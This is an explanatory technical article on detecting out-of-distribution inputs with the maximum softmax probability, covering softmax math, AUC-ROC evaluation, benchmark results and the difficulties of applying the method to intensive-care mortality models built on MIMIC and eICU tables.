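# Out-of-distribution detection with the maximum softmax probability, and why it is hard to apply to clinical tables

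## Classifiers, confidence and patients unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution detection means noticing that an input is unlike the data a model learned from, preferably before anyone acts on the model's output. Suppose a hospital uses a model to estimate, from the first two days of a stay in intensive care, how likely a patient is to die before discharge. The model works well enough for years, and then patients with COVID-19 arrive. *Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) uses the pandemic as its example, because the training data of a model built before the outbreak might contain nobody with these combinations of symptoms. Its predictions for COVID patients should therefore be less certain. But an ordinary model has no step that checks whether a patient resembles the training data, so it calculates the new patient's probability of death exactly as it would anyone else's.

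Older clinical tools handle unfamiliar patients with a hand-written list of exclusions. APACHE IV, a scoring system that estimates the chance of death from the first 24 hours of data, gives no prediction for burns patients, certain transplant patients and a few other groups, as Pollard, Johnson and colleagues explain in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* (2018). Such a list only covers patients somebody thought of in advance, so one written in 2018 could not have included COVID-19. A hospital would rather have a test that runs automatically on every record and needs no list. The simplest candidate uses the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the largest probability the model gives to any outcome, and treats a low value as a warning.

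### From logits to probabilities

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. For the hospital model, the input is a row of numbers describing a patient, and the classes are "dies in hospital" and "survives to discharge". Developers fit the classifier to a training set, a collection of past cases with known outcomes, by adjusting its parameters until its outputs match those outcomes well. They then measure its performance on a test set of cases they kept out of training.

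The test set normally comes from the same pool of patients as the training set. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "closed-set assumption" for the assumption that the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. A good test score is therefore evidence of how well the classifier will perform on similar patients, but much weaker evidence of how well it will perform on anyone else.

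Before it gives any probabilities, a neural network classifier computes one raw number per class, which researchers call the logit of that class. Logits can take any value, including negative ones. The softmax function converts them into probabilities. With $K$ classes and logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the probability of class $i$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a model predicts one of three outcomes for patients after intensive care: discharge home, discharge to another care facility, or death. For one patient, the three logits are 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each exponential by this total gives probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these, 0.67.

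Softmax probabilities depend only on the gaps between the logits, so logits of 12, 11 and 10 give the same probabilities as 2, 1 and 0. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, and multiplying the original logits by ten raises it above 0.9999. An unusual input that pushes the logits far apart will therefore produce a very confident prediction, whether or not the training set contained anything like it. The probabilities also always add up to one over the listed classes, which leaves none for "none of these".

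With two classes, the model needs only one output, the probability of death $p$, because the probability of survival is $1 - p$. The maximum softmax probability is the larger of the two, so it can never fall below 0.5. A patient with a predicted death risk of 13% gets a maximum softmax probability of 0.87, and so does a patient with a predicted risk of 87%.

### What counts as a different distribution

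Data are in-distribution (ID) if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if they come from a different one. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) expresses the ID condition as $P_{train}(X,Y) = P_{test}(X,Y)$, where $X$ stands for the inputs and $Y$ for the labels. This definition applies to sources of data, not to single patients. A 60-year-old woman with pneumonia in a new hospital may have a record that could just as well have come from the hospital that supplied the training data. Researchers therefore have to decide in each study which records to count as OOD, and the choice differs between fields.

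Much of the disagreement is about what has changed. In covariate shift, the distribution of the input features changes, while in semantic shift, classes appear that were absent from training. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates both with images. A photograph of a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has no bicycle class. Night photographs of objects from the training classes are a covariate shift, because the pictures look different but the system still has the right labels for them.

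Whether a new kind of patient is a semantic or a covariate shift depends on the model's classes. If a classifier picks one diagnosis from a list of known diseases, the first COVID-19 patient is a semantic shift, because every label the classifier could give is wrong. The same patient is a covariate shift for the mortality model, because the classes are still death in hospital and survival, and only the pattern of measurements has changed.

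Research on images usually reserves the term OOD for new classes. *COOkeD* (2025), for instance, treats covariate-shifted inputs as ID, on the grounds that the classifier should be able to classify them. Ulmer and colleagues instead count a patient as OOD when the input distribution differs from the training distribution. They consider a new class very unlikely in a clinical task with two outcomes, so the mortality model would have no OOD patients under the image convention.

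The definition of covariate shift in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* also requires that $P(Y|X)$ stay the same, meaning that any given set of measurements implies the same risk as before. Ulmer and colleagues drop this condition, which seems sensible for hospitals because a new disease could easily change the risk that a particular oxygen reading implies.

### Uncertain outcomes and missing experience

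A patient's record never fully determines the outcome. Suppose a hundred past patients had nearly the same measurements and fifty of them died. A model that gives the next such patient a 50% risk is about as accurate as it can be, and data from a thousand more patients like them would not change that figure much. Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data*, call this aleatory uncertainty (other authors write "aleatoric"). Patients with different outcomes can have similar measurements, and distinguishing them takes additional or better measurements.

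Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing which model is best. If the training set contains three patients with a rare disease, many different models will fit those three equally well but predict quite different risks for a fourth. Training on more patients with the disease would reduce this uncertainty.

An ordinary risk score estimates the overlap between the outcome classes. Meijerink and colleagues point out that it doesn't necessarily capture uncertainty from a shortage of data, and that classifiers often give unjustifiably high probabilities to points far from the training data. This makes it hard to use the maximum softmax probability as a warning in mortality prediction. The score is lowest when the predicted risk is near 50%, and patients in that range may well be very sick people of a kind familiar from the training data. If the model gives a 3% risk of death to a patient unlike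 anyone in the training set, that patient gets a score of 0.97, which triggers no warning.

A good estimate of epistemic uncertainty would not automatically solve the problem. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that methods which estimate it become worse at separating ID from OOD inputs as the amount of ID data grows. This is likely because large amounts of ID data determine the model's parameters precisely, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty about any input, including OOD inputs.

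### Two days in intensive care as one row

Research on OOD detection in patient records relies heavily on two public collections from the United States. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, holds 61,532 intensive-care stays. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes the current version, which holds 94,458 stays by 65,366 people and draws on admissions from 2008 to 2022. The other collection, eICU, holds 200,859 stays at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, as Pollard and colleagues report. The Boston hospital does not take part in the eICU program, so the two collections are independent.

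The usual task is to predict, from the first 48 hours in intensive care, whether the patient will die before leaving the hospital. In *Multitask learning and benchmarking with clinical time series data*, Harutyunyan, Khachatrian and colleagues (2019) defined the version of this task for MIMIC-III that later studies borrowed. They excluded patients under 18, hospital admissions with several intensive-care stays or transfers between units, and stays that were of unknown length, shorter than 48 hours, or without any observations in the first 48 hours. That left 21,139 stays by 18,094 patients. The patient died in hospital in 2,797 of these stays (13.23%).

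The ID patients for this model are therefore a narrow group, adults with one uninterrupted stay who were still in intensive care after two days. The table excludes people who died on the first day or were well enough to leave on it. A model that predicted survival for everybody would be right 86.77% of the time, so high confidence in survival is normal and not a sign that a patient is especially well understood.

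The raw record of a stay is a stream of readings at irregular times, with many more readings for some patients than for others. A classifier for tables needs the same columns for everyone. Harutyunyan and colleagues start from 17 clinical variables:

- diastolic, systolic and mean blood pressure, heart rate and capillary refill rate (how quickly color returns to the skin after pressure)
- respiratory rate, oxygen saturation and the fraction of oxygen in the air the patient breathes
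- four entries from the Glasgow coma scale, a measure of consciousness: eye opening, verbal response, motor response and the total
- glucose, pH, temperature, height and weight

Meijerink and colleagues adopt the features that the benchmark uses for logistic regression. They take seven time windows from each variable's readings: the full series, the first and last 10%, the first and last 25%, and the first and last 50%. In each window they compute the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, skew (how lopsided the readings are) and number of measurements. With 17 variables, that makes 17 × 7 × 6 = 714 columns. Heart rate alone fills 42 of them, including its mean over the last 10% of the series, which is a little under five hours for a patient with a full 48 hours of readings.

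Finally, they put every column on a common scale by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so 0 is average for that column and 3 is three standard deviations above average. Ulmer and colleagues, who build their rows the same way, fill missing values with the column's mean. A test that nobody ran therefore looks much like a test with an average result, although the column that counts measurements may show that it wasn't run.

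The 714 columns contain far fewer than 714 separate facts about a patient. For example, the highest heart rate over the whole period is also the highest in at least one of its two halves, and other columns overlap in similar ways. Some columns also partly reflect hospital practice. If a ward starts checking glucose twice as often, the glucose count columns rise even if patients' glucose levels haven't changed.

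Clinical tables can also contain errors. MIMIC-III records weight under eight codes, in kilograms, ounces and pounds, and Harutyunyan and colleagues had to convert them all to kilograms. A missed conversion from pounds would list an 81-kilogram patient at 179 kilograms. MIMIC-IV is deliberately released without data cleaning, and Johnson and colleagues warn that it may contain implausible values.

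Later studies changed the procedure slightly. To compare MIMIC-III with eICU, Ulmer and colleagues kept only the 14 variables that appear in both datasets, so they dropped capillary refill rate, height and weight. Their table has 14 × 7 × 6 = 588 columns. In *Unmasking the Chameleons*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná (2023) switched to MIMIC-IV, kept the same windows and statistics, and added variables that do not change over time.

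| Study | Collection | Size after filtering | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meijerink and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 21,139 stays | 13.23% |
| Ulmer and colleagues | MIMIC-III | 21,139 stays | 13.23% |
| Ulmer and colleagues | eICU | 38,072 stays | 12.53% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | MIMIC-IV | 18,180 patients | 12.57% |
| Azizmalayeri and colleagues | eICU | 54,826 patients | 6.77% |

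One eICU cohort has little more than half the death rate of the other, which is odd because both teams started from the same published preprocessing pipeline and kept adults who stayed at least 48 hours. Azizmalayeri and colleagues removed patients with missing values, while Ulmer and colleagues filled in the gaps. That should have made the Azizmalayeri cohort the smaller of the two, but it is much larger. Whatever the cause, two models described as "trained on eICU" can be fitted to quite different typical patients.

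## The maximum softmax score and its first experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the maximum softmax probability as a simple score for later methods to beat. It works with any ordinary classifier:

1. Train the classifier in the usual way, on ID data only.
2. For each new input, compute the softmax probabilities and keep the largest.
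3. Flag the input if that number falls below a threshold.

This requires no retraining or OOD examples, and it adds almost no computation because the classifier already computes the probabilities. The user has to choose the threshold. A hospital that can tolerate flags on 5% of its ordinary patients could set it at the 5th percentile of the scores on ID test data. Hendrycks and Gimpel avoided the choice by reporting the AUC-ROC, which here is the chance that a random OOD example gets a lower maximum probability than a random ID example (50% for a useless score).

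Hendrycks and Gimpel argue that softmax probabilities are poor measures of confidence but can still rank inputs usefully. When they fed images of random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. They attribute this to the exponential function in the softmax, which exaggerates small differences between logits. To see how the ranking can still be useful, suppose the classifier gives a top probability of 0.99 to most real digits and 0.91 to most noise images. A probability of 0.91 is far too high for a noise image, but a threshold of 0.95 would still separate most of the noise from most of the digits.

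### The 2016 experiments

For each test, Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on one dataset and took OOD examples from other sources. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small color photographs in 10 and 100 classes, the OOD images came from SUN, a collection of photographs of 397 kinds of scene. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the OOD images included handwritten characters from Omniglot and printed characters from notMNIST.

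For text, they trained a classifier on 25,000 IMDB film reviews labeled positive or negative, and tested it on customer reviews of products. They also trained news topic classifiers with some topics left out, and a tagger that labels each word in *Wall Street Journal* text by part of speech, such as noun or verb. The last column of the table gives the average maximum probability on the outside examples.

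| Training data | Outside data | AUC-ROC | Mean confidence outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| MNIST digits | Omniglot characters | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST digits | notMNIST characters | 85% | 92% |
| IMDB film reviews | Customer reviews | 95% | 62% |
| 15 newsgroup topics | 5 other topics | 75% | 65% |
| 40 Reuters topics | 12 other topics | 95% | 47% |
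| *Wall Street Journal* | Tweets | 80% | 81% |
| *Wall Street Journal* | Weblogs | 61% | 93% |

The notMNIST result supports both claims. The digit classifier's maximum softmax probability averaged 92% on images that contained no handwritten digits, but real digits usually scored even higher, so the score ranked 85% of pairs correctly.

The weblog result is the weakest, and Hendrycks and Gimpel note that those examples are unusually close to the training data. Newspapers and weblogs share the same parts of speech, so a tagger trained on news can be right about many words in a weblog, and its confidence in those cases is justified. But confidence can still be low on shifted data when the labels apply to both datasets. Product reviews can also be "positive" or "negative", yet the film-review classifier's confidence on them was barely above 50%, the minimum for two classes.

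The speech recognizer was a recurrent network that outputs speech sounds over time, and at most moments it predicts a "blank" with high confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore dropped the blank's logit before computing the softmax. They mixed the test recordings with eight kinds of background noise, such as trains and restaurants, which more than doubled the recognizer's errors. The AUC-ROC was 98% to 100% for every kind of noise, and 85% for Chinese speech.

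The paper is not entirely clear about which ID examples these figures include. Its general description keeps only the test examples that the classifier got right, but its section on images says that all test examples count. The figures seem to leave out errors. ID images make up 49% of the examples when CIFAR-10 is compared with random noise, but only 43% for CIFAR-100, although both test sets hold 10,000 images. The CIFAR-100 classifier got 20.7% of its test images wrong, against about 5% for CIFAR-10, which would roughly explain the gap. Leaving out errors makes the task easier, since misclassified images also tend to have low maximum probabilities.

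### Detecting errors, and a detector that did better

Hendrycks and Gimpel also used that tendency to predict the classifier's mistakes on ID data. The AUC-ROC for separating correct from wrong predictions was 97% on MNIST, 93% on CIFAR-10, 87% on CIFAR-100 and 82% on film reviews. The probabilities were again misleading when taken literally, because the average confidence in a wrong answer was 86% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10.

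Chat language models show the same pattern. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 14 of them on multiple-choice questions. The models' maximum probabilities did not match how often they were right, but among models that did well on the questions, wrong answers had lower maximum probabilities than right ones.

The 2016 paper also introduces a detector, called an abnormality module, that beat the paper's own baseline. The authors attached a decoder to the classifier and trained the two together, so the decoder learned to reconstruct the input from the classifier's internal activations. Then they froze those parts and trained a few extra layers to tell clean training examples from deliberately distorted ones. On MNIST, the module raised the average AUC-ROC from 93% to 100%. On speech, it raised the average from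 80% to 97%, even though it was trained on simple synthetic noise and tested on recordings of real places.

The baseline's 80% on speech is much worse than the near-perfect scores above because Hendrycks and Gimpel used a different network for this test, one whose accuracy barely fell under noise. It misclassified 29.69% of the clean test frames (short slices of audio) and 30.43% of the distorted ones. The softmax score had detected restaurant noise with an AUC-ROC of 98% on the recurrent network, but it reached only 68% on this one, while the abnormality module reached 95%. The noise was just as foreign to the training data in both cases, but it disturbed this network less, and the maximum softmax probability depends on that disturbance.

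### What the score reduces to with two classes

Most clinical risk models have two classes, and there the score takes a very simple form. Let $z$ be the logit of death minus the logit of survival. The softmax then gives a probability of death of

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} = \sigma(z)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The probability of survival is $\sigma(-z)$. Since $\sigma$ always increases, the larger of the two probabilities is

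$$\text{MSP} = \sigma(|z|)$$

The score therefore ranks patients by $|z|$, the distance of their logit difference from zero, and nothing else about the patient affects it.

With two classes, some other scores give the same detector as the maximum probability. Entropy, $-p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$, measures how evenly the probability is spread. It is highest at $p = 0.5$ and falls equally on either side, so it also depends only on $|z|$. *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* (Maaz, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) proves that the maximum probability, entropy and four other common scores all rank inputs identically when there are two classes.

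Temperature scaling does not change the AUC-ROC either. It is a common method of calibration, which means adjusting probabilities to match observed frequencies, and it divides every logit by a constant $T$. The score becomes $\sigma(|z|/T)$, which has different values but ranks the examples in the same order, and the AUC-ROC depends only on that order.

A calibration that adds an intercept is different. It replaces $z$ with $az + b$, so the point of lowest confidence moves from $z = 0$ to $z = -b/a$. Suppose developers train a mortality model on equal numbers of deaths and survivals because deaths are rare. At the MIMIC-III cohort's death rate of 13.23%, the model will overestimate everyone's risk. The standard correction adds $\ln(0.1323/0.8677) = -1.88$ to $z$. For three invented patients, this gives:

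| Patient | $z$ | Risk of death | MSP | Entropy | MSP with $T = 2$ | MSP after adding −1.88 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.92 |
| B | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| C | 3.0 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

Patient A is the most suspicious of the three by the original score, by entropy and after temperature scaling. After the intercept correction, A is the least suspicious and B the most. A threshold of 0.7 would now flag B instead of A, although neither the patients nor what the model learned about them has changed. Anyone who reports a softmax detector on a two-class model should therefore say whether the intercept was corrected. They need not also test entropy, which ranks patients in the same order as the original score when there are only two classes.

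With three or more classes, these equivalences no longer hold. Maaz and colleagues give the example of probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5, 0), which have the same maximum but entropies of 1.03 and 0.69. Changing the temperature can also reorder inputs. Logits of (1, 0, −10) give a maximum probability of 0.73, and logits of (1.4, 0, 0) give 0.67. Doubling all the logits changes these maximums to 0.88 and 0.89, which reverses the order. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (2024) recommends scores based on margins computed from the raw logits because rescaling cannot reorder them.

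### Why unfamiliar images often lower confidence

The method assumes that unfamiliar inputs make a classifier uncertain. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, because it only teaches the classifier to tell the ID classes apart. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu, 2021) tries to explain why the assumption still holds fairly often on images.

Their explanation starts from the activations in the network's last layer before the softmax. A deep network learns to respond to features that distinguish its training classes and to discard most other information. An unfamiliar image usually has few of those features, or odd combinations of them, so the last-layer activations tend to be weaker. Weak activations shrink all the logits toward zero, which makes the probabilities more even, as a high temperature does.

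In one test, Pearce and colleagues trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and then gave it about 100 million random pixel patterns. The patterns that got the highest confidence all had digit-like features.

Detection also depends on how the classes are arranged in the last layer, and it can be poor even when accuracy on ID data is high. The researchers trained small networks on three MNIST digits, with the final weights either fixed in various arrangements or learned, and used pictures of clothing as OOD data. Every arrangement gave a test accuracy of about 99.5%, but the AUC-ROC was high only when the class directions were evenly spread or learned.

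This argument is weaker for simple, low-dimensional data. With few input variables, a network has little to filter out, and an obvious way to make an outlier is to multiply a normal example by a large number. In the common type of network that Pearce and colleagues discuss, this scaling makes the activations larger and the prediction more confident. The problem is limited for images because pixels have a maximum brightness, but a mistyped laboratory value can be almost any size.

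Pearce and colleagues also estimated what causes the score's errors. They trained networks on five small image datasets, using the other four as OOD data each time. The maximum probability averaged an AUC-ROC of 87.7%, and entropy 88.4%. Of the 11.6 points separating entropy from a perfect score, they attribute 7.4 to OOD images whose last-layer activations overlap with those of ID images. No score computed from those activations could separate such images. The other 4.2 points came from OOD images landing in regions of high confidence and from ID images that were hard to classify. When they instead fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the maximum probability averaged 99.0% on five other datasets.

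### The objection that label uncertainty is not unfamiliarity

Li and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the whole approach is misconceived. A softmax probability expresses uncertainty about which of the known labels fits best, not about whether the input comes from a new distribution. A model can therefore be confident about an input from a new distribution or uncertain about one from the training distribution.

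A classifier can be highly confident about an unfamiliar input. Li and colleagues trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then tested it on dogs. It confidently classified many of the dogs as trucks, with confidence nearly identical to that for real trucks, so a threshold on confidence could not reliably separate the two. Larger models have similar failures. Detectors based on the logits of ImageNet classifiers did about as well as chance on photographs of striped textures, a class that ImageNet lacks.

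A classifier can also be uncertain about an ID input. Many ImageNet photographs are clearly ID but show objects from several classes, so more than one label is correct and a good classifier should divide its probability between them. When Li and colleagues compared these photographs with images of new classes, the AUC-ROC was only about 60%.

A much larger experiment supports this part of the objection. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers that shared the ResNet-50 architecture but were trained differently. The maximum softmax probability separated OOD images from correctly classified ID images with an AUC-ROC of 90.72%, but from misclassified ID images with only 67.70%. A detector based on distances to training examples scored 89.13% and 83.96%, so it confused misclassified ID images with OOD images much less.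 *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar overlap in classifiers trained on partly wrong labels, and warns that reducing errors need not remove it.

The objection is right that a low score has at least two possible causes and that a high score guarantees nothing, but some of the supporting evidence is less convincing. Li and colleagues set a threshold that accepted 95% of the ID examples for a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another. The same threshold accepted 95.6% of the examples from SNLI, a dataset built from image captions. But SNLI uses the same task and labels, so the model's high confidence may well have been justified.

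Benchmark mistakes can also make detectors look worse than they are. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose OOD set included one of the training classes. Correcting this raised the AUC-ROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

The main reply to the objection is that the score takes almost no extra computation and often works. Li and colleagues themselves call it "still highly competitive". *MARVEL* (2026) introduces a way to train classifiers and compares several scores on the resulting models, using three medical image datasets. The maximum softmax probability did best on all three, with AUC-ROCs of 90.87%, 85.16% and 91.68%, while a nearest-neighbor score stayed between 69% and 73%. A score that doesn't directly measure whether an input is out-of-distribution can still be useful if the two agree on the data at hand, but this has to be checked for each new kind of data.

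### Where the score stands on natural images in 2026

After ten years, the baseline is no longer among the best detectors for natural images, but it still beats some of the methods meant to replace it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, compared 11 scores on 11 ImageNet classifiers and on six architectures trained on CIFAR-100. The table gives AUC-ROCs for five of them. Near-OOD images closely resemble the training data, and far-OOD images clearly differ from it.

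| Score | ImageNet, all | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | CIFAR-100, all | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 82.01% | 77.17% | 85.24% | 75.99% | 78.06% | 74.95% |
| Largest logit | 80.83% | 75.54% | 84.36% | 77.43% | 78.62% | 76.84% |
| Energy | 75.81% | 71.75% | 78.52% | 77.49% | 78.53% | 76.98% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 87.34% | 79.93% | 92.28% | 79.28% | 75.38% | 81.23% |
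| VarRatio | 89.08% | 81.98% | 93.82% | 80.74% | 76.54% | 82.84% |

The energy score combines all the logits into one number without converting them to probabilities. Mahalanobis++ and VarRatio (Lee and Kang's own score) use distances between the network's internal activations for an image and the average activations of each class. On ImageNet, the maximum softmax probability beats the two logit scores and trails VarRatio by about seven points. On CIFAR-100, it has the lowest overall average of all 11 scores, but it beats both distance scores on near-OOD images.

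These averages hide large differences between classifiers. The energy score ranges from 52.5% to 90.4% across the 11 ImageNet models. On an older ResNet-50 common in benchmarks, it reaches 88.79% on far-OOD images, compared with 84.56% for the maximum softmax probability. *DAVIS* (2026) reports the opposite on another ImageNet classifier, with 82.48% for the maximum softmax probability and 75.60% for energy. Krumpl and colleagues likewise found that no detector was best for every training method, although the maximum softmax probability was among the lower-ranked ones on average.

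A detector with a respectable AUC-ROC can still miss many OOD images. In Lee and Kang's ImageNet tests, with thresholds set to accept 95% of ID images, the maximum softmax probability also accepts 61% of the OOD images, and VarRatio accepts 42%.

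## Scoring a detector by AUC-ROC

The AUC-ROC summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. Meijerink and colleagues calculated it for intensive-care records using Hendrycks and Gimpel's procedure, which takes a trained classifier, ID examples that were not used to train it, and OOD examples.

1. Give every example in both sets a novelty score, such as 1 minus the maximum softmax probability.
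2. Pool the two sets and sort them by score.
3. Start with a threshold above the highest score and lower it past one example at a time, flagging everything at or above it.
4. At each step, compute the true positive rate (the share of OOD examples flagged) and the false positive rate (the share of ID examples flagged).
5. Plot the true positive rate against the false positive rate and measure the area under the curve.

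The curve is the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC, and the area under it is the AUC-ROC (many papers write AUROC).

Suppose four ID patients have novelty scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40, and three OOD patients have scores of 0.04, 0.30 and 0.45. Lowering the threshold gives:

| Threshold | OOD patients flagged | ID patients flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.45 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.45 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
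| 0.40 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.30 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.10 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 4 |
| 0.05 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.04 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.02 | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 |

The curve has a height of 1/3 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis, 2/3 over the next half and 1 over the last quarter. The area is therefore 1/12 + 4/12 + 3/12 = 8/12, or 0.67.

Counting pairs gives the same number. The three OOD patients and four ID patients form 12 pairs. The OOD patient at 0.45 scores higher than all four ID patients, the one at 0.30 scores higher than three, and the one at 0.04 scores higher than one, so the OOD patient has the higher score in 8 of the 12 pairs. The two methods agree because the curve moves right by a quarter each time the threshold passes an ID patient, and its height there is the share of OOD patients who scored higher than that ID patient.

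AUC-ROC counts a tie between an in-distribution and an out-of-distribution patient as half a correct ranking. Ties matter for softmax scores because, with two classes, 32-bit arithmetic rounds the top probability to exactly 1 once the logits differ by more than about 17. All patients past that point tie, even if their logits are very different. Ranking patients by the size of the logit difference avoids this.

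### Which ID examples to use

The ID examples must be held out from the classifier's training data. A flexible classifier can fit its training patients so closely that it gives nearly all of them a confidence of 0.99, while new patients from the same hospital average, say, 0.85. If the training patients served as the ID set, the AUC-ROC would be high even when the "OOD" patients were ordinary, because the score would be separating training patients from new ones. This problem is even worse for detectors that measure the distance to the nearest training example, since every training row is at distance zero from itself.

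An easy check is to use a second batch of ordinary test patients as the OOD set, which should give an AUC-ROC of about 0.5. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for software agents that learn by trial and error, reports a similar check on undisturbed runs of a simulated moon landing. It labels the steps after the point where a disturbance would normally start as OOD. One detector still reached 0.81, presumably because its score drifts upward during a normal run. A hospital study could have the same problem if its OOD patients had been in intensive care for longer.

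Even when all the ID rows are test rows, the AUC-ROC depends on whether the model already has other rows from the same people or sources. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *CCD*, measured AUC-ROCs 5.2 to 15.8 points higher with ID rows from these familiar sources than with ID rows from new ones.

### Detecting strangers and predicting deaths

Clinical papers often report two AUC-ROCs for one model, and they are easy to confuse. The usual one measures performance on the prediction task. For mortality prediction, it is the probability that a random patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a random patient who survived. The detection AUC-ROC measures how well the detector's score separates OOD patients from ID patients, regardless of who died.

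Suppose the model had predicted death risks of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10 and 0.60 for the four ID patients above, and only the last one died. A risk of 0.60 gives a maximum softmax probability of 0.60 and so a novelty score of 0.40. The model ranked the patient who died above all three survivors, so its AUC-ROC for predicting death is a perfect 1, but its AUC-ROC for detection is still 0.67.

A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence of a good result on the other. The simplest neural network that Azizmalayeri and colleagues tried on MIMIC-IV had an AUC-ROC of 75.6% for predicting deaths. When they used the maximum softmax probability of the same type of network to tell eICU patients from MIMIC-IV patients, the AUC-ROC was 13.4%.

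### Values below one half

An AUC-ROC of 13.4% is much worse than guessing. A random eICU patient has a higher novelty score than a random MIMIC-IV patient only about 13 times in 100. The detector usually ranks the out-of-distribution eICU patients as more familiar than the MIMIC-IV patients, so anyone who used it to decide which predictions to check would mostly check the wrong patients.

The score carries information about where a patient came from, and reversing its sign would raise the AUC-ROC from 13.4% to 86.6%. But the reversal only helps if one knows in advance which kind of OOD patient will arrive. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also trained the network on patients from one care unit and used patients from the hospital's other units as OOD data. There the maximum softmax probability scored 66.0%, so a hospital that reversed the sign because of the eICU result would have made detection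 worse for patients from its own other units, with an AUC-ROC of 34.0%.

A value near 0.5 can also be misleading, because it may come from two strong effects that cancel out. For example, if all ID patients have novelty scores between 0.02 and 0.40, half of the OOD patients score 0.45, and the other half score 0.01, the AUC-ROC is exactly 0.5. Half of the OOD patients score above every ID patient, and half score below. Yet a rule that flagged scores below 0.02 or above 0.40 would catch every OOD patient with no false alarms. A histogram of the two sets of scores would show this pattern.

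### What happens when OOD patients are rare

The AUC-ROC does not depend on how common OOD patients are. This makes results easier to compare across test sets, but it gives little information about how many alarms will be correct.

Suppose a hospital sees 10,000 patients, of whom 1% are OOD, and its detector catches 80% of OOD patients while flagging 10% of ID patients. It catches 80 of the 100 OOD patients and also flags 990 of the 9,900 others. Of its 1,070 alarms, 80 are right, or about one in 13. With the same detector and different shares of OOD patients, the numbers are:

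| OOD share | OOD patients caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 500 | 89% |
| 10% | 800 | 900 | 47% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7.5% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 999 | 0.8% |

This detector would look good in a paper. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width, these rates correspond to an AUC-ROC of 0.93, which is "excellent" on a rough scale that Hendrycks and Gimpel offered in a footnote and called debatable. For half of the alarms to be correct at an OOD share of 1%, the detector would have to catch the same 80 patients while flagging only 0.8% of ID patients.

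Accuracy is no substitute, because it would favor a detector that never raised an alarm. That detector would make only 100 mistakes on these patients, while this one makes 1,010 (990 false alarms and 20 misses). Some papers report a "detection error" instead. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) defines it as the average of the miss rate and the false alarm rate at the best possible threshold. This average treats ID and OOD examples as equally common, which would rarely be true in a hospital outside a major outbreak.

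Precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall, or the true positive rate, is the share of OOD examples caught. Plotting precision against recall at every threshold gives a second curve, and the area under it is the AUPR. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) recommends this curve when positives are rare. It explains that a classifier that does no better than chance gets an area equal to the share of positives in the test set, so the baseline is 0.5 only when there are as many positives as negatives.

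The AUPR depends on the mix of examples in the test set, which is useful only if the mix is realistic. In the 2016 experiments, the maximum softmax probability had an AUC-ROC of 95% both for telling customer reviews from film reviews and for telling scene photographs from CIFAR-10. With OOD examples as the positives, the AUPR was 60% for the reviews and 97% for the photographs. Much of that gap arose because OOD examples made up 11% of the pooled reviews but 67% of the pooled images.

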